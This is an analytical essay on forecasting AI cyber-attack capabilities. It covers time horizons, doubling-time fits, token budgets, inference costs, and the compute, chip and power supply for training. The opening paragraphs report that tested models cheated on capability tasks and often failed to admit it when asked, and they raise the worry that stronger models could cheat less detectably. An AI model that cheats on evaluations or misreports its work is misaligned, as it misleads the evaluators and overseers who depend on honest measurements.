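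An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI's staff read the records of its published capability tests by hand, and to the best of AISI's knowledge no successful cheating has gone uncaught in those results, though reviewers may have missed some. Asking the models whether they cheated isn't a reliable check either, because they often failed to acknowledge what they had done.

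When testers catch a model cheating, any way they score the attempt can bias the result. Marking it as a failure may understate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Suppose testers fail 12% of attempts for cheating, spread evenly over all tasks. The model then needs a 91% success rate on the remaining attempts to score 80% overall. With a gentle slope ($k = 1$), this cuts the measured 80% horizon by 60%. Counting cheats as successes may overstate the model's ability. Discarding them can also overstate it if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, because this removes attempts it would probably have failed without cheating.

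METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating, and the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. It also quotes METR as saying that it considers none of the figures a robust measurement.

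The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. On a trend that doubles every 4.2 months, a factor of 24 is 19 months of progress, so the choice of scoring rule alone could place the same model well behind the trend or far ahead of it.

If models cheat at a steady rate, this distorts the doubling time less than it distorts a single time horizon, because it affects old and new models alike. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it tries to cheat, which is somewhat reassuring about the trend so far. But better models may cheat in ways that reviewers find harder to detect. Scores would then rise faster than ability, and the fitted trend would not show the difference.

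### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where exponential growth looks like a straight line, and fit a line. AISI uses only the most capable model at each point in time. This is sensible for tracking the frontier, but it introduces a small bias. A model joins the series when its estimated horizon exceeds all earlier ones, so it is more likely to be included if its horizon happens to be overestimated.

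With so few models, one odd result could skew the fitted line. AISI checked for this by refitting the trend with each model left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on any single model. The range still matters for planning, because over 24 months a doubling time of 4.1 months gives 58-fold growth, while 5.0 months gives 28-fold.

The range of 4.1 to 5.0 months covers only part of the margin of error. Leaving out one model can't reveal errors that all the models share, such as overestimated human times for long tasks. The check also keeps the same starting date and type of curve, and it covers only models from before Mythos Preview. Token budgets are another source of error. METR has complained that many readers overstate the precision of its horizons, and AISI's horizons use a similar method with even fewer long tasks.

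### Three curves through the same points

A straight line on such a chart implies a constant doubling time, but other curves can fit the same past data. Growth may follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and later levels off. It may also speed up, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

The table compares three curves for a horizon that is 1 today. The exponential doubles every 4.7 months. The S-curve currently grows at the same rate but has a ceiling of 10. On the accelerating curve, the next doubling takes 4.7 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

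| Months from today | S-curve | Exponential | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 34 | 110 |
| 36 | 9.8 | 202 | 14,000 |

Fifteen months back, the highest and lowest curves differ by a factor of 1.7. A single measured horizon can easily be off by a factor of 2, so a handful of past measurements aren't enough to distinguish these curves. Two years ahead, the curves differ by a factor of 13, and three years ahead by more than 1,400. The accelerating curve reaches infinity in month 47, so it can't stay accurate for long, but it could be as accurate as the others over the next year or two.

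*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) is the most prominent attempt to fit an S-curve. METR had dismissed the idea that growth would level off soon, partly because its own S-curve put the turning point far ahead. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that growth had already passed its turning point, in June 2025. Their curve's squared error was about a twelfth that of METR's exponential.

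This comparison is weaker than it sounds. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizons, so a few recent models with long horizons outweigh all the others. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where an error of a factor of 2 counts the same for every model. A curve fitted to minimize one measure of error will look better on that measure. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that they tested the curves on the same data used to fit them, and that their more complex curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's.

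Their explanation of why growth might slow deserves more attention than their fit. They treat ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training added from late 2024. Each follows its own S-curve, so one can take over as the other levels off, and the product may look exponential throughout. In their fit, the base model's contribution passed its turning point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. After that, only another advance on the scale of reasoning could keep up the pace. Their forecast and METR's stay close until about July 2026, then diverge.

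Later data soon went against the paper's forecast. The newest model in its dataset, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, or about 7 to 9 hours after the correction for noisy task times. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows that the next model released after the analysis was well above the predicted curve. The essay compares the paper to years of official forecasts that solar power was about to level off and that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. Cyber results after July 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra's success on a range where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, don't look like a plateau either.

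Still, one bad forecast doesn't refute the idea behind it. The essay's examples were chosen because the forecasters were wrong, and by its own account airspeed records did level off. A version of Ge and colleagues' argument also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, under the blunter title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The claim that progress depends on a supply of new breakthroughs remains plausible, but the data don't support a particular date for the end of that supply.

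For people who distrust every model of AI progress, the essay offers a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, by which a trend of unknown cause will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has run for $T$ years, the chance that it survives another $t$ years is

$$P = \frac{T}{T + t}$$

Dating the trend from 2019 gives $T = 7$ and a 22% chance that it ends within two years. That chance rises to 50% if the trend is taken to be AISI's faster doubling, which began in late 2024 and gives $T = 2$. The rule is grounds for doubting predictions of an imminent plateau that come without a reason, but not for confidence in a cyber forecast three years out.

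Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a fairer comparison of eight types of curve, using four measures of AI progress, including METR's horizons. It fitted each curve to earlier data and tested mainly how accurately the curve predicted the following six months. Progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines, one for models without reasoning training and one for models with it, described progress best overall. Reasoning training brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast.

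Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. Its test also covers much shorter forecasts than planners need. The three curves in the table would barely differ over the next six months, so an accurate forecast for that period does little to show which curve is right.

The fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three emphasise programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Many cyber tasks can also be checked automatically, so it is plausible that the acceleration in AISI's data is real and has the same cause. If so, the faster pace may not extend to parts of an attack that are hard to check this way.

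### How past forecasts have fared

Forecasters in this field have mostly underestimated progress. In its original paper, published in March 2025, METR found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that rate, they would have grown 2.4-fold over the next nine months, but METR reports that they grew about sixfold.

AISI has also been too cautious. Its 8-month doubling time was only an upper bound, but AISI replaced it within three months, and Mythos Preview soon exceeded the new 4.7-month trend too. AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range was more clearly wrong.

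Anthropic underestimated how quickly competitors would approach Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. When it announced the model in April 2026, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a similarly capable one, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Within weeks, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step corporate attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview at the time.

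How wrong Anthropic was depends on how strictly "similar" is read. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon pulled ahead of GPT-5.5 on AISI's ranges and clearly beat it on harder tests. On Irregular's test of complete attack scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within about two percentage points of Mythos Preview in July, and its GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high as Mythos Preview in September. So even on a strict reading, a competitor overtook Mythos Preview in about five months, sooner than the low end of Anthropic's range. Anyone who had planned on a year's head start, the middle of that range, would have had less than half that time.

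Some forecasts have held up. In late 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be on trend, but the plausible range for its time horizon was 75 to 350 minutes, which is wide enough to fit quite different trends.

These misses don't mean that the next forecast will also be too low. Most of them come from the same two events, the arrival of reasoning models and the jump in spring 2026, so they provide fewer independent tests than they seem to. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few AI forecasts have been resolved to show how well calibrated the methods are. Forecasters also learn from their misses, as AISI did when it repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. A forecaster who keeps adjusting upwards after each surprise will eventually overshoot if growth slows.

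## How much of the gain comes from letting models run longer?

AISI's 4.7-month doubling time comes from tests that capped every model at 2.5 million tokens per task. Because the cap stayed the same in these tests, better models must account for most of the growth, though newer models may also have used more of their allowance. When AISI gave the strongest models 20 times as many tokens, their estimated time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14. A forecast therefore depends on the token budget it assumes and on whether budgets will keep growing.

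### Why cyber tasks reward extra tokens

An agent can spend extra tokens on one longer attempt or on several separate ones. A longer attempt lets it back out of a dead end, repair an exploit that crashed, or check a guess before building on it. Separate attempts help when success is partly luck. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

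$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. The real gain is usually smaller, because an agent that misses the key idea once tends to miss it again. An average success rate of 5% could also mean that the agent always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, so repeated attempts would gain nothing.

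Extra tokens are most useful when the agent can tell whether it has succeeded. In hacking, this is usually clear at once, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether the advice was good. AISI's tests even confirm when the agent has found the right flag.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much such feedback helps on benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, letting models answer repeatedly raised their scores by 25 percentage points if they learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points if they didn't. On HealthBench, where models respond to medical queries and another model grades them against doctors' criteria, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Larger budgets don't always help with programming tasks either. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, going from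 about 16 million tokens to 30 million added just 0.3 points.

They also compared one long attempt with ten short ones with the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but helped much less on tasks where the agent works on a computer over many steps. Newer models gained less from splitting than older ones, and a few did worse. The comparison didn't include cyber tasks, but a network attack also has many steps that depend on one another, so ten separate attempts that each stop at step 9 would not complete a 32-step attack.

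### AISI's tests with larger budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models from November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older models gained less. In AISI's tests, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

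McFadyen and colleagues included AISI's cyber runs in their study, in which ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 made five attempts at each of 71 tasks. All ten were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token cap, with improvement defined as a gain of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That is a low bar, but it means none of the models had reached its limit in these tests.

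The cap on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, was 100 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Later data are more mixed, with three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined still improving at the cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stalled, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack.

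AISI's follow-up post, *More compute, more capability*, reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. It puts the human time for the range at roughly 20 hours, compared with 14 in the earlier paper, which is another sign that human times for long tasks are uncertain.

Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found the successful run by any model that used the fewest tokens. Token use in these runs rose roughly as human completion time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes people twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute-long task, millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week's work. These figures rise faster than the fitted power implies, so they are only a rough guide. A fixed token cap therefore cuts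 off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's time horizon.

These AISI publications draw on overlapping sets of runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lyptus Research provides a more independent check with its own collection of tasks. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the token budget from 2 million to 10 million.

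### A steeper trend at 50 million tokens

AISI also fitted the trend for leading models of the past year, and it was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For example, if the horizon doubled every 6 months at the smaller budget, it would double every 3.75 months at the larger one. After a year, the horizon would have grown 4-fold at the smaller budget and about 9-fold at the larger one.

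Both trends hold the token budget fixed, so growing budgets don't explain this. The steeper trend reflects newer models making better use of the same 50 million tokens. A 2.5-million cap partly hides that improvement by ending attempts early. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of AISI's cyber tasks, solved them more reliably, and needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. However, according to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

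The 60% can't be used to shorten the 4.7-month doubling time to 2.9 months (4.7 / 1.6), because the two figures come from different sets of models. The 4.7-month estimate covers models from late 2024 to February 2026, while the 60% measures how much the budget matters among models released over a single, later year. Those later models may have a different trend even at 2.5 million tokens, especially since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already beaten the earlier trend.

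The 60% is uncertain. A horizon of 14 hours is longer than the suite's longest task, which is 12 hours. In May 2026, AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate time horizons. The follow-up post estimates these horizons with a statistical fit that includes a penalty term, and METR's correction in March showed that too strong a penalty can exaggerate growth. So there is good evidence that larger budgets reveal faster progress, but much weaker evidence for how much faster.

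### What twenty times the tokens buys

Increasing the horizon from 2 hours to 14 is a factor of 7, or 2.8 doublings, which takes about 13 months on a trend that doubles every 4.7 months. Raising the token budget 20-fold therefore gains as much as waiting a little over a year for better models. On average, each doubling of the horizon takes about 2.9 times as many tokens.

The other published comparisons give similar rates, although Lyptus uses a different reliability threshold.

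| Comparison | Token budget | Time horizon | Doublings | Tokens per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, strongest models, 80% reliability | 2.5M to 50M | 2 to 14 hours | 2.8 | 2.9 times |
| AISI, one recent model, 80% reliability | 2.5M to 50M | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 2.6 | 3.2 times |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex, 50% reliability | 2M to 10M | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 1.8 | 2.5 times |

All three rates are higher than the 1.6 to 2 times implied by the AISI runs that succeeded with the fewest tokens. This is probably because those runs were also the luckiest. A model that must succeed four times out of five also needs enough tokens to recover from mistakes.

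Raising the token budget once gives a one-time gain. Suppose testers move from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million over a year, while better models double the horizon every 4.7 months at any given budget. The horizon grows 5.9-fold from better models and 7-fold from the larger budget, or about 41-fold in total, which looks like a doubling time of 2.2 months. If the budget then stays at 50 million, the horizon grows only 5.9-fold in the second year. Extrapolating the first year's pace would give a forecast for the end of the second year that is seven times too high.

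To get the same boost again, testers would have to raise the budget to 1 billion tokens, and then to 20 billion. With steadier growth in budgets, the number of doublings per year is

$$\frac{12}{D} + \frac{\ln g}{\ln 2.9}$$

where $D$ is the doubling time in months at a fixed budget and $g$ is the factor by which budgets grow each year. If budgets grow 2.9 times a year, the horizon gains one extra doubling a year, and a doubling time of 4.7 months becomes 3.4 months. It returns to 4.7 as soon as budgets stop growing.

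AISI cites an Epoch AI test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing programs, work that would have taken an engineer weeks. Time may limit runs longer than that. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours. At the same speed, a run with 20 times as many tokens would take almost 13 days, and another 20-fold increase would bring that to more than eight months. Several agents working in parallel could shorten this, but only for the parts of an attack that don't have to happen in order.

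### What longer runs cost

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that time-horizon trends leave out the cost of the work. He proposes an "hourly" cost, which is the cost of running an agent on a task at its time horizon, divided by the hours the task would take a human. METR wants to measure the best performance a model can reach, so it lets agents run until they stop improving, with little regard for cost. If hourly costs are rising, the trend shows what is possible at increasing expense, and practical use will fall further and further behind it.

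Ord estimated hourly costs from a METR chart. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of around 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as a human software engineer. OpenAI's older o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord concluded that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable growth in inference compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that much of the recent progress on benchmarks in general has been possible only with more costly models.

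Ord acknowledges that his analysis covers few models, that METR's price estimates for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, and that he didn't plot hourly cost against release date, which is the most direct way to test whether costs are rising over time. He found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which is weaker evidence of rising costs.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds mainly to another of Ord's essays, on reinforcement learning, but it also addresses this one. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more tokens, but objects that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, and so missed how quickly the same ability gets cheaper. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million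 to reach that score in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability generally falls 5- to 10-fold per year, so a job costing $50,000 today might cost $5,000 in a year.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold per year, depending on the level of performance, but Epoch AI considers it poor evidence here because it didn't account for reasoning models. Even the 5- to 10-fold rate may not last. Developers cut costs partly by training small models to imitate large ones, and Epoch AI notes that such models are more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

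I think Ord and Epoch AI disagree less than it appears, because Ord describes the price of an ability when it first arrives, while Epoch AI describes how that price changes afterwards.

If a new cyber capability costs ten times what an attacker will pay, and that cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year, the attacker could afford it in 12 to 17 months. High inference costs would then delay the spread of a capability more than they would limit what the best models can do.

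A forecast that adds falling costs to the 4.7-month trend would count some of the progress twice. Costs fall partly because newer models need fewer tokens for the same task, which already raises time horizons at a fixed budget.

Token use can also rise because models are given bigger tasks, just as an eight-hour job costs more in wages than a one-hour job. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this kind of increase from using more tokens on the same task, and concludes that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable inference scaling. AISI's trend supports that conclusion for cyber tasks, since horizons doubled every 4.7 months on a fixed budget.

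Current prices leave room for larger token budgets. In the tests AISI reported in March 2026, attempts capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. GPT-6.2 Astra was more expensive, at $168 for its median run on Zero Energy, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, 50 million tokens cost $115, or about $8 per hour of human work for a task that takes a human 14 hours. If each 20-fold increase in tokens kept raising the time horizon 7-fold, the hourly cost would be about $23 at 1 billion tokens and $67 at 20 billion, still below Ord's figure of $120 per hour for a human engineer.

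Nobody has shown that the returns hold that far out, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, it fell at first as budgets grew, then rose. Past a certain point, most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

### Is there enough computing capacity?

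Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4 times a year. Demand seemed to be growing about 10 times a year, judging by imperfect indicators such as the number of tokens Google processes. If demand kept outgrowing capacity, the price of using the best models would rise, and everyday users would move to smaller ones.

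Capacity to run agents has since grown faster than the May estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, agentic inference capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The higher figure uses an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. Both matter for agents because a long record of earlier steps takes up memory, and chips often spend more time moving data than calculating.

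Each doubling of the time horizon takes 2.9 times the tokens, so this 4.6-fold growth would add about 1.4 doublings per year if all of it went into longer runs. But much of it will go to other uses. More people and companies are running agents, and Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord's report for the policy research centre GovAI, notes that if each copy of a model needs more inference compute, developers may be able to run fewer copies at once.

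A compute shortage would affect mass use far more than a single determined attacker. In May, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second with a large open-weight model. Even at the low end, they would produce a billion tokens in two seconds. A government or a well-funded criminal group could therefore keep raising its token budgets through a shortage that priced out ordinary users.

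Longer runs are an inefficient substitute for more training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match the original. At that rate, if training compute missed one year of fivefold growth, models would need about 9.5 times as much inference compute per task to make up for it. Agentic inference capacity, growing 4.6 times a year, would take about a year and a half to increase that much.

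## Can training compute keep growing?

Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, but the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing only 2.5-fold. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures also show that a dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance than it did a year earlier. As long as training compute grows faster than the supply of chips, each new generation of models needs a larger share of the world's chips, which can continue for a few years at most.

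The fivefold rate mostly describes older models. The closed frontier models of 2026 have no published estimates of training compute, and data on closed models are limited after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Growth may already have slowed without anyone outside the companies knowing.

### What a larger training run needs

The number of operations in a training run is

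$$C = N \times P \times u \times T$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $P$ is the peak number of operations each chip performs per second, $u$ is the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and $T$ is its length in seconds. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a forecast from 2024. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so at full speed the run would have reached about $10^{26}$ FLOP. It used $4 \times 10^{25}$, which puts $u$ at 40%. Even perfect utilisation would raise compute only 2.5-fold, and developers could make that gain only once.

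Chips also work faster when they store each number in fewer bits. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. But common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, they have little or no room to shrink further.

Developers could run the same chips for longer, and training runs have lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010. But a long run commits the developer to the chips and methods it started with. If better methods triple what a given amount of compute achieves each year, and better chips add 49%, each year of waiting makes a run of the same length and cost about 4.5 times as productive. At that rate, a developer that must finish by a fixed date does best to start about eight months before it. A two-year run ending on the same day would achieve only about 40% as much.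 So runs can grow from the roughly three months typical of GPT-4's generation to perhaps eight, but hardly beyond a year.

Most of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from running more chips in parallel, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned.

### How long can a rising share fill the gap?

When *AI in 2030* came out, a single frontier training run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. If training compute grows fivefold each year and installed capacity grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year, and by late 2030 one run would need every AI chip in the world.

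Growth at this rate would have to stop well before then, because no company has close to all the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. If a company with a 15% share devoted 80% of its chips to one run, that run would take 12% of the world's capacity. The yearly doubling would reach that level in the autumn of 2027. The 2024 forecast used a higher limit. It assumed that the best-equipped company in the United States might control a third of the country's AI capacity and put 80% of that into one run, or about 26% of the country's total. Applied to the whole world, that limit would be reached in late 2028.

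Extending training runs from 100 days to eight months would multiply compute by 2.4 without any extra chips, allowing fivefold growth to continue for another 15 months. However, devoting 80% of a company's chips to a single run would leave little for its customers. Large developers have reportedly used 60 to 80% of their compute to run models, and they need the revenue.

The leading companies can also keep increasing their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the total supply.

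### When would a run reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP?

Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that training runs of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade. Such a run would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. *AI in 2030* extrapolates the existing trend to $10^{29}$ FLOP by 2030.

To date these milestones, take $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP as the size of the largest runs in mid-2025. This is an assumption, but a plausible one. If about 9 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the time, 2.5% of them running for 72 days at Llama's utilisation would have produced $5.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP is 400 times larger than the starting value, and at a growth factor of $g$ per year it arrives after

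$$t = \frac{\ln 400}{\ln g}$$

years. The table also shows what happens if growth is fivefold at first and then drops to the rate of chip supply. The last column assumes that runs don't get longer.

| Growth in training compute | Reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Share of world capacity in one run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year throughout | Early 2029 | 33% |
| 5 times for three years, then 2.5 times | Autumn 2029 | 20% |
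| 5 times for two years, then 2.5 times | Mid-2030 | 10% |
| 5 times for one year, then 2.5 times | Spring 2031 | 5% |
| 2.5 times a year throughout | Early 2032 | 2.5% |

The 2024 forecast therefore holds even if fivefold growth ends around mid-2027 rather than lasting until 2030, as long as chip supply then keeps growing at its present pace. The starting value matters less than the growth rate. If the largest runs of mid-2025 were half as big as assumed, the date would be five months later at fivefold growth and nine months later at 2.5-fold growth.

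### A one-time boost from reinforcement learning

Developers have also been able to outpace the chip supply by changing what they used training compute for. In 2025 the reinforcement learning stage, which trains models to reason, typically took between $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, while the largest training runs, such as that of xAI's Grok 3, exceeded $10^{26}$. Developers could therefore multiply the compute used for reinforcement learning without adding much to the total.

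Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 units to 110, and a second tenfold increase raises it to 200. A third raises it to 1,100, more than five times the previous total, so by then reinforcement learning can no longer be scaled up tenfold without a large increase in total compute.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated that reasoning compute would catch up with total training compute within about a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months, the pace suggested by the jump from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, to its successor, o3. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, which was then growing about fourfold a year.

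On that schedule, the catch-up would have ended around the middle of 2026, but outsiders can't check this because developers don't publish how they divide their compute. GPT-6 Astra's large gains in cyber tests came in September 2026, so either the catch-up took longer than Epoch AI expected or other improvements took its place.

The end of the boost matters more if reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compared OpenAI's benchmark results and found that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Developers starting from a tiny base could achieve much of such an increase in a year or two. With total compute growing fivefold a year, another 10,000-fold increase would take almost six years. Ord's estimate comes from one company's early reasoning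 models, and better training methods could reduce the reinforcement learning compute needed for the same gain.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. A process called advanced packaging joins the two. Nearly all leading AI chips pass through the factories of one Taiwanese company, TSMC.

Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic dies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains that logic was easier to get because phone and computer makers use the same production lines, and AI companies could outbid them for capacity. Memory and packaging had few other buyers to outbid, so growth depended on new production lines.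 Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. An executive at Micron, one of the three main suppliers, called the shortage the biggest gap between supply and demand in 25 years in the industry.

The figures behind Epoch AI's estimate suggest how fast the bottleneck is easing. TSMC's monthly packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold during 2024 and 1.9-fold during 2025, based on the midpoints of the estimates. The market for high-bandwidth memory also grew 1.9-fold in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion. More powerful chips presumably account for most of the difference between this 1.9-fold growth and the 2.5-fold growth in computing power.

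Logic chips have since become scarce as well. In March, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that wafers for TSMC's 3-nanometre process were running short (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*).

Recent data on the overall trend are mixed. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, though it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. As of the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips. But the computing power of shipments from Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

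None of this rules out Epoch AI's 2024 forecast that a single developer could have 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030 (with a range from 20 million to 400 million), enough for $9 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025. If that total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 780 million by the end of 2029, and the developer would need 13% of them. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan would slow this growth far more than a memory shortage would.

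### Electricity

In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on training. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP is 5,000 times larger than Llama 3.1's, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, that 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama 3.1's requirement, or 6 gigawatts. *AI in 2030* puts the largest runs at about 10 gigawatts if the trend continues.

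American power stations produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so a few gigawatts more is a small increase nationally. The difficulty is connecting to the grid, because the operator must first study how each new power station or data centre will change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

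Developers with enough money have started generating their own power to bypass the queue for grid connections. SemiAnalysis describes an OpenAI campus in Texas with no grid connection, where more than 500 engines supply 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment. The engines can generate over 2.1 gigawatts, which leaves a margin for cooling and breakdowns. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) predict that by 2028 more than half of the data centres added each year will rely on on-site power. They also work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this market, but the Texas campus shows that on-site power works at gigawatt scale.

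On-site generation costs more than grid power, but not enough to stop a company that can afford the chips. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast put the cost of power infrastructure at about 40% of the cost of the chips by 2030. By December 2025, Epoch AI was arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, as its overview *AI energy use* shows. Grid queues probably delay projects and raise their cost without setting a firm limit on training.

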